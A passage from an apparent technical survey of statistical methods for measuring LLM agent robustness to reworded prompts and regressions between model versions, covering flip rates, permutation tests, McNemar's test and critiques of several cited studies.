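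A rough formula for this bias is

shortfall ≈ 0.4 × (standard error of the difference in accuracy) / accuracy

In the example, it gives 0.4 × 0.136/0.6 = 0.09, slightly more than the exact 0.08. Five runs of each task in both conditions would raise the average ratio to 0.96, and five runs of 165 tasks would raise it to 0.98.

The other three measures are less reliable. With five rewordings and one run of each task per rewording, the same agent would have a flip rate of 48%, a spread of about 22 points and a worst-case accuracy of 8%, even though wording doesn't affect the agent's performance. Adding variants also widens the spread and lowers worst-case accuracy, so scores on these two measures from five variants and from twenty aren't comparable.

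Three of Princeton University's reliability metrics are capped ratios. An agent may score 1 on them by luck even if the perturbation slightly degraded its performance, although Princeton interprets a score of 1 as no degradation. An agent whose performance did not degrade will often score below 1.

The simplest remedy is a repeated baseline, in which the tester runs the original wording again, as many times as the reworded version, and calculates the same measure between the two sets of original runs. If the flip rate is 45% between the two sets of original runs and 48% between original and reworded runs, the rewording explains very few of the flips. For average performance, reporting the uncapped difference in accuracy with its standard error is better still, because that difference averages zero when the rewording has no effect on accuracy.

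### Comparing distributions of outputs

A permutation test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. In the first airline example, the agent refused three times in five with the original message and once in five with the reworded one. If the wording made no difference, all 252 ways of splitting the ten results into two groups of five would be equally likely, and 132 of them (52%) give a difference at least that large. Five runs each are therefore too few to show that the fall from 60% to 20% reflects sensitivity to the wording. With 25 runs each and the same rates, the figure would be below 1%.

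Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, extend this idea to free text, where nobody has labelled the answers as right or wrong. Their method, developed at the University of Cambridge, has four steps:

1. Collect k answers to the original prompt and k answers to the changed one.
2. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate how similar the answers are. One set of similarities, P0, covers pairs of original answers. The other, P1, covers pairs with one original and one changed answer.
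3. Measure the distance between the distributions P0 and P1. This is the effect size.
4. Shuffle the 2k answers into two new groups B times and recalculate the distance each time. If c shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + c)/(1 + B).

Shuffling requires no new calls to the model and no assumptions about the shape of the distributions. It assumes only that if the change had no effect, the answers would be exchangeable, meaning that any assignment of them to the two groups would be equally likely. An update to the model between the two batches of answers would violate this assumption.

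Rauba and colleagues caution that a large p-value shows only that the test found no shift in meaning under the chosen measure of similarity, not that the two distributions are the same. For instance, an embedding may place "I have cancelled your booking" very close to "I have not cancelled your booking".

The choice of P0 and P1 can also hide a large change. Suppose an agent refuses to cancel half the time with the original wording and always cancels with the new one, and the similarity is 1 for two identical decisions and 0 otherwise. Half the pairs of original answers match, and so do half the pairs of one original and one new answer, since every new answer is a cancellation and half the original answers are. The two distributions are the same, so the test will almost certainly miss the change. Including the similarities among the new answers, which all match, would reveal it. A small p-value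 from this method is still good evidence of a change, but comparing the success rates directly is safer for pass-or-fail results.

The published applications illustrate the test more than they prove it is sensitive. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, a 2024 preprint, put different "Act as..." instructions in front of a question. Medical roles produced consistent answers, while more varied roles produced significantly different ones. In a later comparison of eight models, Rauba and colleagues made some changes that should affect the output and some that shouldn't. With false alarms allowed on 5% of the irrelevant changes, they detected between 2% and 23% of the relevant ones, where guessing would have detected 5%. They treat these rates as a property of each model. Most of the models were small or old (GPT-2 was one of them) and may have ignored relevant changes,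 but the test may also have missed changes in their output.

### Reworded requests and failing tools

Rabanser and colleagues ran their perturbation tests on the same 15 models and two benchmarks as their repeated runs. For the first test, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In the second, the researchers injected faults into tool calls with a probability of 0.2 per call. Most of these faults were timeouts, server errors and rate-limit refusals. In the third, they renamed fields, changed date and time formats, and wrapped the tools' responses in an extra layer. For GAIA, the third test also slightly altered the questions, for instance by removing capital letters and adding "please".

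Most models scored close to 1 for faults and changed formats, but their scores for paraphrases varied much more. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but have trouble with changes in wording.

However, the faults were much milder than a probability of 0.2 suggests. In the published pseudocode, the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The agent sees a failure only if all three retries fail, which happens in 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls. An agent that makes ten calls would see no failures in 81% of its runs, whereas every run in the paraphrase test had a reworded prompt. The near-perfect fault scores are therefore little evidence of how agents handle a tool that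 really stops working. The researchers acknowledge that their faults and format changes cover only part of what agents encounter in practice, and want benchmarks that include changes such as database migrations and new versions of a tool.

Chance may also explain most of the gap in robustness between the least and most accurate agents on Princeton's tracker (0.92 and 0.97). The capped ratio is more biased when accuracy is low, because the same absolute error is then a larger share of the baseline. If every condition had five runs per task and each agent were equally accurate on both benchmarks, the weaker agent would average about 0.95 and the stronger about 0.99 even if perturbations had no effect. Real fragility would then account for only about 0.01 of the gap.

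Rabanser and colleagues also found no systematic link between robustness and the difficulty of GAIA questions. Models that handled faults and format changes well on easy questions tended to do so on hard ones also. The researchers suggest that robustness may depend more on how developers build and train a model than on its ability to reason about a particular task.

### Changes to business prompts

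Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026) at the software company ServiceNow included a repeated baseline in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*. They tested 11 models on four kinds of office work: summarising support cases, summarising chats, answering questions from documents, and extracting details from requests. The inputs came from 420 mostly IT-related problems, such as a laptop that requires a recovery key after an update.

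For each pair of answers, a model first judged whether the content differed. If it did, the researchers checked whether any measure of quality had changed, such as completeness or faithfulness to the source. The score is

1 − (share of pairs with different content) × (share of those pairs with different quality)

If 50 of 100 pairs differ in content and 15 of those 50 differ in quality, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85. The 0.15 subtracted is the share of all pairs whose quality changed, so an improvement lowers the score as much as a decline. The abstract nevertheless states that minor perturbations reduce performance by up to 40 percentage points. That figure appears to come from Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 92.8 out of 100 with identical prompts and 53.4 when the input and output were in different languages. The fall of 39.4 points measures how much more often quality changed, in either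 direction.

Two runs with the identical prompt scored 94.3 on average, even though the researchers used temperature 0 wherever they could. Ordinary run-to-run variation thus accounts for nearly 6 of the points that each model falls short of 100. Relative to this baseline, the average drops were:

- 8.8 points for spelling, punctuation, tone and paraphrase
- 10.3 points for changes of output format
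- 12.3 points for different input and output languages
- 15.1 points for translating the whole prompt
- 18.0 points for moving parts of the prompt around

Ministral 3 8B, a small model, was more robust than most larger ones and ranked third overall. The table compares six of the models, with averages calculated from the published category scores.

| Model | Identical prompts | Average over the five types of change | Drop |
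|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.3 | 90.6 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.3 | 89.2 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 93.9 | 87.5 | 6.4 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 93.5 | 84.9 | 8.6 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 98.3 | 87.5 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.8 | 64.9 | 27.9 |

Ministral had the steadiest results with identical prompts, but it ranks sixth of the eleven models by the drop from that baseline, behind the larger GPT OSS 120B. The raw scores, where Ministral does well, suit a company that wants steady answers whatever the source of variation. The drop is more informative for an engineer who wants to know whether rewriting a prompt will alter the results.

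Averages also hid failures with particular formats. When it had to answer in a data format, Ministral scored about 90 or more with JSON and XML but 58 with YAML. Gemma 3 12B never produced valid XML. These failures matter to any company that feeds the output into other software, but whether they show fragility is debatable, because answering in XML instead of free text requires an extra skill that a model may lack.

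GPT-4.1 generated the test inputs, judged the answers and was also one of the models under test, which may have helped it. Bogavelli and colleagues tested each change separately, so the results don't show what happens when a customer writes in a second language and also makes spelling mistakes.

### Does sensitivity fade as models improve?

Interest in the subject grew after Sclar and colleagues published *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* in 2023. They changed details such as separators and spacing but not the words. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* cites their work as evidence that trivial formatting changes can cause large swings in accuracy.

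*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned school mathematics problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers. Changing the numbers changed the answer but not the steps of the solution. Models' scores varied between versions of the same problems and tended to fall when the numbers changed. One explanation is that models had memorised some of the original problems. Another is that new numbers can make the arithmetic harder, and a drop for that reason wouldn't show fragility. To separate the two explanations, a tester would have to compare the original with many versions whose numbers are about equally easy to work with.

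Newer models still lose accuracy when their inputs are perturbed. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, *Brittlebench* found that commercial frontier models lost about as much accuracy as open models did, although their average accuracy was higher. Changes to the surface of the text had the largest effect. But each reported drop is the largest from a group of perturbations, and picking the largest of several noisy results exaggerates the effect.

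The documentation for *perturber* cites further findings from Romanou and colleagues (2026) that accuracy fell by up to 12% and that a single perturbation made two models swap places in 63% of cases. The second figure is hard to interpret without repeated runs of the unperturbed test, because two nearly equal models may also swap places between those runs.

The title of *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) expresses the hopeful view that models become robust as they master a task. When accuracy is nearly perfect, a model has to be robust, just as it has to be consistent between runs. If accuracy is 98% both before and after a change to the input, at most 2% of tasks can go from right to wrong and at most 2% from wrong to right, so the flip rate can't exceed 4%. At 70% accuracy, the limit is 60%.

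In that middle range, the evidence is mixed. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* found that the most accurate models it tested were only moderately robust, and that the older Flan-T5-XXL was the most robust. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) asked the same questions in four answer formats. Larger models were more robust, but there was still a clear gap between accuracy in one format and accuracy across all four. Some of that gap would appear even if format didn't matter, since four correct answers are harder to get than one. Training on several formats reduced the problem in both model families tested, and extra multiple-choice training alone could not explain the improvement.

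### Wrong answers or rigid grading?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers grade answers. Many benchmarks extract the answer with a fixed rule, such as looking for a letter after "The answer is". If a reworded prompt leads the model to write "B, because..." instead, the rule may miss the letter and mark a correct answer wrong. Other benchmarks compare the probabilities that the model assigns to each option, without reading a written answer.

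To test this, the researchers graded answers both with such rules and with a language model as judge. The judge's scores varied much less between prompts, and average accuracy rose, which suggests that the rules had been rejecting valid answers. The ranking of models also became more stable. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the average correlation between the rankings of open models under different prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92. Well-designed extraction rules gave similarly low sensitivity to the prompt, so a lenient judge isn't necessary.

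This is strong evidence that grading had inflated earlier estimates, and anyone who reads an old figure for prompt sensitivity should check how the researchers extracted the answers. It doesn't show that individual answers are stable, because rankings and averages can stay the same while many tasks flip between correct and incorrect, as in the example with five tasks. If equal numbers of tasks flip each way, accuracy stays constant under any grading method.

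The argument may also apply to the paraphrase results of Rabanser and colleagues. They attribute the larger losses on GAIA to its open-ended tasks, where an agent that misreads a question may follow a different line of search. τ-bench tasks have few valid sequences of actions. But the grading also differs. GAIA requires a nearly exact match with a reference answer, whereas τ-bench compares databases. If an agent responds to a casually worded question with a casually formatted answer, GAIA's grader may mark it wrong even though the fact is right. Regrading the stored answers with a more tolerant method would show how much of the loss remains.

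*JudgeSense* (2026) argues that even if using a judge model makes a benchmark less sensitive to prompts, the judge's sensitivity to its own prompt still has to be measured. That sensitivity can matter more than run-to-run variation. In one pairing of judge and tested model, *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found that changing the structure of the judge's prompt moved scores by over 5 points, while changing the temperature moved them by at most 0.6. The effect varied between pairings, so there is no standard correction. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two equivalent prompts on ten questions, and the preferred answer stayed the same on eight with one judge and seven with another. Ten questions is a very small sample, but the result suggests that a judge introduces some prompt sensitivity of its own.

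A tester can at least hold the judge's prompt fixed while varying the prompt under test. The judge's errors may still bias every score, but they are less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the rewording. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a fully paraphrased judge prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own validation.

### Who checks that the meaning stayed the same?

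A fall in accuracy shows fragility only if the reworded task still has the same correct result. Suppose an agent solves 80% of tasks and is unaffected by differences in wording, but 5% of the paraphrases omit information that the task requires. Its accuracy falls to about 76% and its robustness ratio to 0.95. Some paraphrases instead make the task easier.

One paraphrase published by Rabanser and colleagues makes the task easier. The original GAIA-style question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The paraphrase begins, "hey so the eiffel tower is in france right? whats the population of paris", so the agent no longer has to work out the country or its capital. In an airline example, from a stronger setting that the main tests didn't use, "3 checked bags" became a few bags "with me", which an agent could reasonably take to mean hand luggage.

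GPT-4o had instructions to preserve all the original information, but the only filters the protocol describes remove leftover formatting and paraphrases shorter than ten characters. Checking all five paraphrases of each of the 165 tasks by hand would mean reading 825 texts, which is tedious but possible. Even checking a random sample of 100 would help. If none of them changed the task, the true rate of faulty paraphrases would probably be below 3%.

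Other groups do more to check their perturbed inputs. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* includes a test only if it passes an acceptance check for its family. The developers of *perturber* measure how well each perturbation preserves meaning, and found two defects in their software this way. Bogavelli and colleagues had language experts review the translated prompts, but nobody reviewed the machine translations of the cases and chats. Bad translations could therefore explain some of the 15-point drop for translated prompts.

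Strict checks limit which inputs a test can include. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* kept only questions that it could restate cleanly in every format, and leaves extending the method to a broader range of natural questions to future work. Real customers sometimes write ambiguous messages. Excluding these messages from a test set gives a cleaner measure of sensitivity to wording, but it leaves out cases where the agent should ask what the customer means.

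A good way to check a paraphrase is to have two people who haven't seen the original work out the correct result separately. If both reach the original reference answer, the paraphrase probably hasn't changed the task. Asking a language model whether the two texts mean the same is cheaper, but that model may miss the same details as the one that wrote the paraphrase.

### An opponent who chooses the wording

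All these experiments sample changes that might occur in ordinary use, whereas an adversary looks for the change that does the most damage. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) therefore treats natural perturbations and adversarial attacks as separate challenges, and Rabanser and colleagues exclude attacks from their study.

Suppose one wording in a thousand makes the airline agent cancel a ticket that it should refuse to cancel. If customers chose their wordings at random, the agent would be right 99.9% of the time, and a tester who tried five random paraphrases would have a 0.5% chance of finding the fault. Someone who could keep guessing at random and see when an attempt worked would need about 1,000 attempts, and clues from the failed ones could reduce that number. If that person shared the wording and others used it, the agent would fail more than 0.1% of the time.

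Worst-case accuracy over a handful of variants is only the worst result among the wordings the tester happened to try. For a deterministic system, testing more wordings can only lower it or leave it unchanged. A failure under an innocent paraphrase proves that the system has a weakness, but passing even five hundred such paraphrases is little evidence that it would withstand someone deliberately searching for failures. To support a claim about such opponents, a developer needs testers who actively try to make the system fail, and should report how many attempts those testers had and what they could see of the system's responses.

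## Experiments that compare versions on a fixed test set

To look for regressions, a tester runs the old and new versions of a system on the same fixed test set. Some tasks will go from right to wrong even when nothing has changed, so the tester also needs to know how often that happens.

### What to hold fixed

Suppose an airline wants to replace the model in its cancellation agent. To find out what the new model does to the results, the tester keeps everything else the same:

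- the tasks and their correct results, including the state of the booking database at the start of each run
- the grader, with its version, prompt and settings if it is a language model
- the agent's instructions, tools and control loop
- any documents or web pages that the agent retrieves, which the tester should save and serve from copies
- the temperature, the time limits and, where possible, the hardware and serving software

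If accuracy then falls, the cause is the new model or its fit with the old instructions. The airline may well rewrite the instructions before release. In that case the tester should also compare the complete old system with the complete new one, because customers will notice that difference. That comparison alone would not show whether the model or the instructions had caused a fall.

The model used as a grader may also be updated, which is easy to overlook. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared the scores that neighbouring versions of three open models gave to the same machine learning proposals. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score as each other, and it replaced 59% of those that version 3.1 had placed in the top 30%. Its comments were still specific to each proposal, so someone who read only the comments would probably have missed the change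 in scoring. Newer versions aren't reliably stricter, as Qwen 3.6 was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than Qwen 3.5.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of versions as essay graders. In every pair, the two versions differed in how harshly they graded, and no pair passed a test for whether both versions agreed equally well with the reference grades.

Graders can also disagree about how much damage an update did. *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied training that steers a model towards answers people prefer. There was no answer key for this, so the study counted a loss whenever a judge rated the new answer below the old one. For one update, losses occurred on 56% of prompts when the judge was a model trained to score answers, 40% when it was GPT-4 Turbo and 24% when it was Llama 3 70B.

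### Recording a baseline and setting a threshold

Before the update, the tester runs the old version several times and stores the outcome of each task in every run, because an overall score doesn't show which tasks the old version could do. The tester should also store the full outputs, so that if the grader changes later, the new grader can mark both versions' answers.

Rerunning the old version alongside the new one is better still, but may be impossible with a hosted model. During the study for *LLM Judges as Raters*, a provider restricted access to Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers noticed within hours because they were regularly sending "canaries", fixed prompts at temperature 0 whose answers should stay the same. A changed answer is only a reason to investigate, since answers at temperature 0 can vary even when the model hasn't changed.

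The team should decide what would block a release before it sees the new results. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, treat the choice as a constrained problem of finding the model that loses the fewest previously correct answers while matching the target accuracy, for instance with overlapping confidence intervals. An airline might allow an overall loss of at most one percentage point and set a stricter limit for a few tasks where mistakes are serious.

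### Negative flips and McNemar's test

A negative flip is a task that the old version gets right and the new version gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. Here is an invented comparison on 1,000 tasks, with one run of each version.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 130 | 200 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

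On a test set of 1,000 tasks, accuracy rose from 80% to 82%, but the new version fails 50 tasks that the old version passed. Researchers use the name "negative flip rate" for two fractions. One divides those 50 failures by all tasks, which gives 50/1,000 = 5%. The other divides them by the tasks that the old version passed, which gives 50/800 = 6.25%.

The two rates are close here because the old version was fairly accurate, but they can be far apart when the old version was weak. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) tested updates to small language models on school mathematics. When Phi 1.5 replaced Phi 1, accuracy rose from 3.4% to 30.0%. Negative flips occurred on 2.0% of all tasks, which was 59% of the tasks Phi 1 had solved. The update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 caused negative flips on 8.5% of all tasks, or 35% of those Llama 1 had solved. The Phi update therefore looks much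 safer than the Llama update as a share of all tasks, but worse as a share of the tasks the old version had solved. The first rate is useful for estimating how many requests an update will break, and the second for a user who relied on what the old version could do.

McNemar's test, which a statistician of that name published in 1947, uses the flips to compare the accuracy of two versions. The 880 tasks with unchanged results don't favour either version. If the versions were equally accurate, each of the 120 flips would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

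(negative flips − positive flips)² / (negative flips + positive flips)

which is 20²/120 = 3.33 in this example. A common correction for whole-number counts subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring, which gives 19²/120 = 3.01 and a p-value of about 0.08. The gain of two points is therefore suggestive but not significant at the usual 5% level. A tester who treated the two scores as independent would have got a p-value of about 0.25, because that calculation ignores the fact that both versions faced the same tasks.

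A release decision usually depends on whether the new version is worse, so *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends an exact one-sided version of the test. It gives the probability of seeing at least the observed number of negative flips if each flip were equally likely to be negative or positive. For 50 negative flips out of 120, this probability is about 0.97, so the example shows no sign of an overall loss.

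McNemar's test treats the tasks as a random sample, so the p-values concern generalized accuracy. The test also doesn't show whether the airline should accept 50 broken tasks in exchange for 70 repaired ones.

### Comparing a version with itself

Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of success on each of 100 tasks, and a tester runs the whole set twice without changing anything. Each task has a 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 probability of passing the first time and failing the second, so the tester should expect 21 of these negative flips, which is 30% of the tasks that passed at first. About 21 other tasks will flip from fail to pass.

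A rule that blocks every release with a negative flip is therefore far too strict. Even if each of the 100 tasks succeeds in 99% of runs, the rule would block an unchanged agent about 63% of the time.

To separate noise from change, let p be a task's success rate under the old version and q its rate under the new one. With one independent run of each, the probability of a flip in either direction is

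p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

Two runs of the old version disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the new version with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these two baselines from the probability of a flip between versions leaves

(p − q)²

So the share of tasks that flip, minus the average of the two same-version baselines, measures the average squared change in success rate. If no task's success rate has changed, this excess is zero on average, however erratic the agent is. Suppose that in the example with 1,000 tasks, two runs of the old version differ on 90 tasks and two runs of the new version differ on 80. The average baseline is 85, so 35 of the 120 flips are excess. Those 35 could come from 35 tasks whose success rates went from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, or from 140 tasks whose success rates changed by 0.5.

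Counting only negative flips and subtracting the old version's baseline can hide damage. Suppose an update raises the success rate on 100 tasks from 0.5 to 0.9 and completely breaks 10 tasks that always worked. The expected number of negative flips is 5 from the improved tasks and 10 from the broken ones, or 15 in all. Two runs of the old version would produce 25 on average, so subtracting the baseline gives −10 even though the update broke 10 tasks.

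Testers can find the broken tasks by rerunning every task that flipped, say ten times with each version. They shouldn't count the original results, because they chose these tasks for having failed the second time. In the self-comparison, the 21 tasks would go back to passing about 70% of the time. Reruns remove false alarms, but they miss tasks that got worse and still happened to pass. A task whose success rate fell from 0.9 to 0.5 has a 45% chance of passing under both versions.

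As a baseline, Kübler and colleagues measured how often the results of Llama 3.1 8B changed when the model stayed the same, using 25,282 tasks at temperature 0. Rerunning the same command changed the result on 1.3% of tasks. Changing the serving software, the number of GPUs or the type of GPU changed it on 2.4% to 2.8%, although in theory none of these should affect the model. They then tested compressed copies, which store or calculate numbers with fewer bits. An 8-bit copy (FP8) changed the result on 8.7% of tasks but had no detectable loss of accuracy.

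They conclude that a high flip rate isn't evidence of degradation, and criticise a rule of thumb that rejects a model if 5% or more of its tasks flip. They are right about average accuracy. But the 8.7% flip rate is several times the rerun baseline, so compression did change the answers to many tasks, with the gains and losses cancelling out. Those changes would still matter to someone who depends on particular answers.

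The appropriate baseline depends on what the update involved. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) studied flips that occur when engineers convert image-recognition models to 8-bit arithmetic for small devices. The conversion uses a sample of calibration data, so the baseline was to repeat the conversion with a different sample. In one model, keeping the most influential type of operation at full precision repaired 55% of the flips. A new calibration sample alone repaired 46%, so the 55% is weak evidence that this type of operation caused the flips.

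### Flips in real updates

Researchers first measured negative flips in image recognition. Xie, Lai and colleagues applied the measure to language in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021). They trained BERT, an early language model, on text classification tasks, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing, and then replaced it with newer or larger models. Negative flips affected at least 2% of test cases in every update, and often far exceeded the gain in accuracy. On one task, a larger model raised accuracy by 0.35 points but had negative flips on 2.8% of cases.

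They also retrained the same model with a different random seed. Averaged over seven tasks, this caused negative flips on 4.3% of cases, compared with 4.6% for the switch to the larger model. Most of the flips after the switch could therefore have come from retraining alone. Their remedies support this interpretation. A majority vote of five newly trained copies of the original model cut the flips between seeds from 4.3% to 1.9% without using the old model's answers.

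These classifiers were deterministic once trained, so running one twice would have produced no flips. Rerunning a fixed model and retraining it from scratch measure different kinds of noise. A developer who plans to retrain needs a baseline from retraining, while a customer who only switches between two finished models needs one from reruns.

Schumann and colleagues studied a more routine update, adding new training data for a text classifier. They averaged the weights of the old and new models, choosing the mix to preserve the new model's accuracy, and this reduced negative flips by up to a factor of three.

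Echterhoff and colleagues extended this work to generative language models. They fine-tuned successive versions of a base model in the same way for each task, as a company would when its supplier released a new version. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, accuracy was almost the same with Llama 1 (72.7%) and Llama 2 (72.9%). But negative flips affected 10.3% of the test items, so positive flips must have affected slightly more. Updates with larger gains in accuracy tended to cause fewer negative flips, partly because a weak old version has few correct answers that an update could turn into wrong ones.

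Echterhoff and colleagues then trained an extra component to keep the new model's behaviour close to the old one's wherever the new one erred. It cut negative flips on HellaSwag by 41%, but it also raised accuracy to 79.5%, which reduced errors by about a quarter. Negative flips would have fallen by the same proportion if they had stayed a constant share of all errors, so the component's effect on compatibility is smaller than the 41% figure suggests.

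They also proposed counting cases where both versions are wrong but give different answers, since users may have learned to work around a familiar mistake. For summaries, which receive a score instead of a pass or fail, they counted the share whose score fell. After the Llama update, the average score rose slightly, but 49% of summaries scored lower. About half would score lower even if small random differences were the only change.

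In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) asked whether a company could predict which answers an update had broken. They tested six updates to Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on six benchmarks of multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code. The newest model dates from April 2025.

The simplest warning signal was the new model's confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer. Other signals measured how far the update shifted the model's probabilities or internal representations. Sheng and Lu scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen negative flip above a task that stayed correct, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 in the five updates between models of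 similar ability. On harder mathematics and on code, shifts in probability more often added useful information, but the best signal varied between updates.

These scores cover only tasks that the old version got right, but a company doesn't know which live requests the old version would get right. When all the MMLU-Pro questions were included, the score for confidence fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably because confidence is also low on questions that both versions get wrong, where going back to the old version doesn't help.

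Sheng and Lu nevertheless tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model. This corrected some answers but lost others that the new model had got right. Only one of the examples they highlight showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on a set of 164 programming problems, or about three more correct answers. They also chose the signal after seeing the results, so a company that had to choose it in advance would probably do worse.

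They used one run per version at temperature 0 and describe the resulting labels as deterministic. Kübler and colleagues' reruns suggest that some labels might change on other hardware. The programming set had only 10 to 17 negative flips per update, so a few changed labels could alter which signal looks best.

### Measuring change in each task's success rate

Repeated runs allow a tester to compare success rates on each task instead of single results. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, borrowed a method from clinical psychology called the Reliable Change Index. Therapists use it to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than the test's own error. In Cacioli's version, each task takes the place of a patient:

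index = (new success rate − old success rate) / S

S, the estimated noise in the difference, is √(SE_old² + SE_new²), where SE_old and SE_new are the two versions' standard errors. Each standard error is the standard deviation of success rates across tasks, multiplied by √(1 − r). The reliability r measures how well one half of a task's runs agrees with the other half. A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

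Cacioli ran 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times per model at temperature 0.7.

| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Smallest change that counts as reliable | 0.167 | 0.107 |
| Tasks reliably better | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Tasks reliably worse | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Median size of these changes | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The gains of 1.6 and 2.8 points are thus net results of both improvements and losses. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and Qwen 3 at law, while both improved in the other three subjects tested.

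The main weakness is that the threshold is too low for ten runs. If a task's true success rate is 0.5 under both versions, the difference between two sets of ten runs has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.25/10) = 0.22, which is larger than Llama's threshold of 0.167. Success rates from ten runs move in steps of 0.1, so a change of 0.2 exceeds the threshold for either pair. An unchanged task at 0.5 would show a change of at least that size about 50% of the time, although the method is supposed to raise false alarms only 5% of the time. An unchanged task at 0.9 would still show one 24% of the time.

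The threshold is too low for tasks of medium difficulty because the method uses one value of S for each pair of models. Many tasks always pass or always fail, so they have almost no noise and lower the estimate. Cacioli acknowledges that noise differs between tasks, but calls the single threshold conservative because separate thresholds for each level of difficulty found even more changes. That is hard to reconcile with the noise that ten runs must produce on tasks of medium difficulty.

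Cacioli also checked the counts against a permutation test that shuffled the version labels 1,000 times. For Qwen, the 306 improvements exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled counts (299), but the 254 deteriorations did not. This doesn't show that the deteriorations were noise. The percentile is almost exactly what one would get by tossing a coin for the direction of each of the 560 changes. If the test worked this way, it kept the number of changed tasks constant, so improvements and deteriorations could never both exceed the limit. It could then show that improvements outnumbered deteriorations, but not that there were more changes than chance would produce.

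For Llama, the paper is inconsistent about whether both counts exceeded the limit of 229. It reports 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations, which are both above the limit but add up to 591 changes, while a limit of 229 fits a total of 426. The paper uses both totals. Among the 952 tasks that were not stuck at 0 or 1 under both versions, it gives the share of reliable changes as 44.7% in one place and 62.1% in another. The percentages in the table match the lower total and amount to 220 improvements and 206 deteriorations, both below the limit.

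Two different thresholds may explain the discrepancy. Recalculating the standard errors from the published accuracies and reliabilities for all 2,000 tasks gives a threshold of about 0.21 instead of 0.167. A change of 0.2 would exceed 0.167 but not 0.21. Even with the higher threshold, a task that stayed at 0.5 would be wrongly flagged as changed about 26% of the time.

Cacioli then compared the Llama results with single runs at temperature 0. The single runs showed no change on 179 (42%) of the 425 tasks that the index classed as reliably changed. Of the 329 tasks that flipped between single runs, 83 (25%) had no reliable change. The abstract describes this as falsely flagging 25% of unchanged items, but 83 is only about 5% of the unchanged tasks. Because the index wrongly flags many tasks as changed, the 42% isn't an accurate measure of how many real changes single runs miss. The model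 may also behave differently at temperature 0 than at 0.7.

Despite these problems, the central finding holds, at least for Qwen. Half of its 560 reliable changes were 0.9 or larger, and an unchanged task would almost never move that far in ten runs. The average change on the 652 tasks not stuck at 0 or 1 was 0.67. If the excluded tasks didn't change, the net gain of 2.8 points consists of about 12 points of gains and 9.5 points of losses. For Llama, many of the smaller changes may be noise, but it isn't possible to tell how many from the published figures.

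A better test would shuffle the twenty individual results for each task between the two versions, or run the old version another ten times and count the "reliable changes" between its two sets of runs. Counting only changes of at least 0.5 would also keep the false alarm rate to about 4% for a task with a 0.5 pass rate, though that could still produce dozens of false alarms across 2,000 tasks. Cacioli recommends at least three runs per task as an alternative to single runs that takes little compute. Three runs make an average over many tasks more precise, but they can't identify which tasks broke, because the noise in one task's change would have a standard deviation of up to 0.41.

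### What a pass shows

If a test finds no significant loss, the new version may be as good as the old one, or the test may have been too small to detect the difference. The power of the test, meaning its chance of detecting a loss of a given size, helps to distinguish these possibilities. For N tasks, a flip rate f and a true loss of d, Kübler and colleagues show that the power depends on

d × √(N/f)

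If 12% of 1,000 tasks flip, a one-sided test at the 5% level detects a one-point loss 23% of the time, a two-point loss 57% of the time and a three-point loss 86% of the time. Detecting a one-point loss 80% of the time would take about 7,400 tasks. More flips make a loss of the same size harder to detect, so an erratic agent needs a larger test set or more runs per task.

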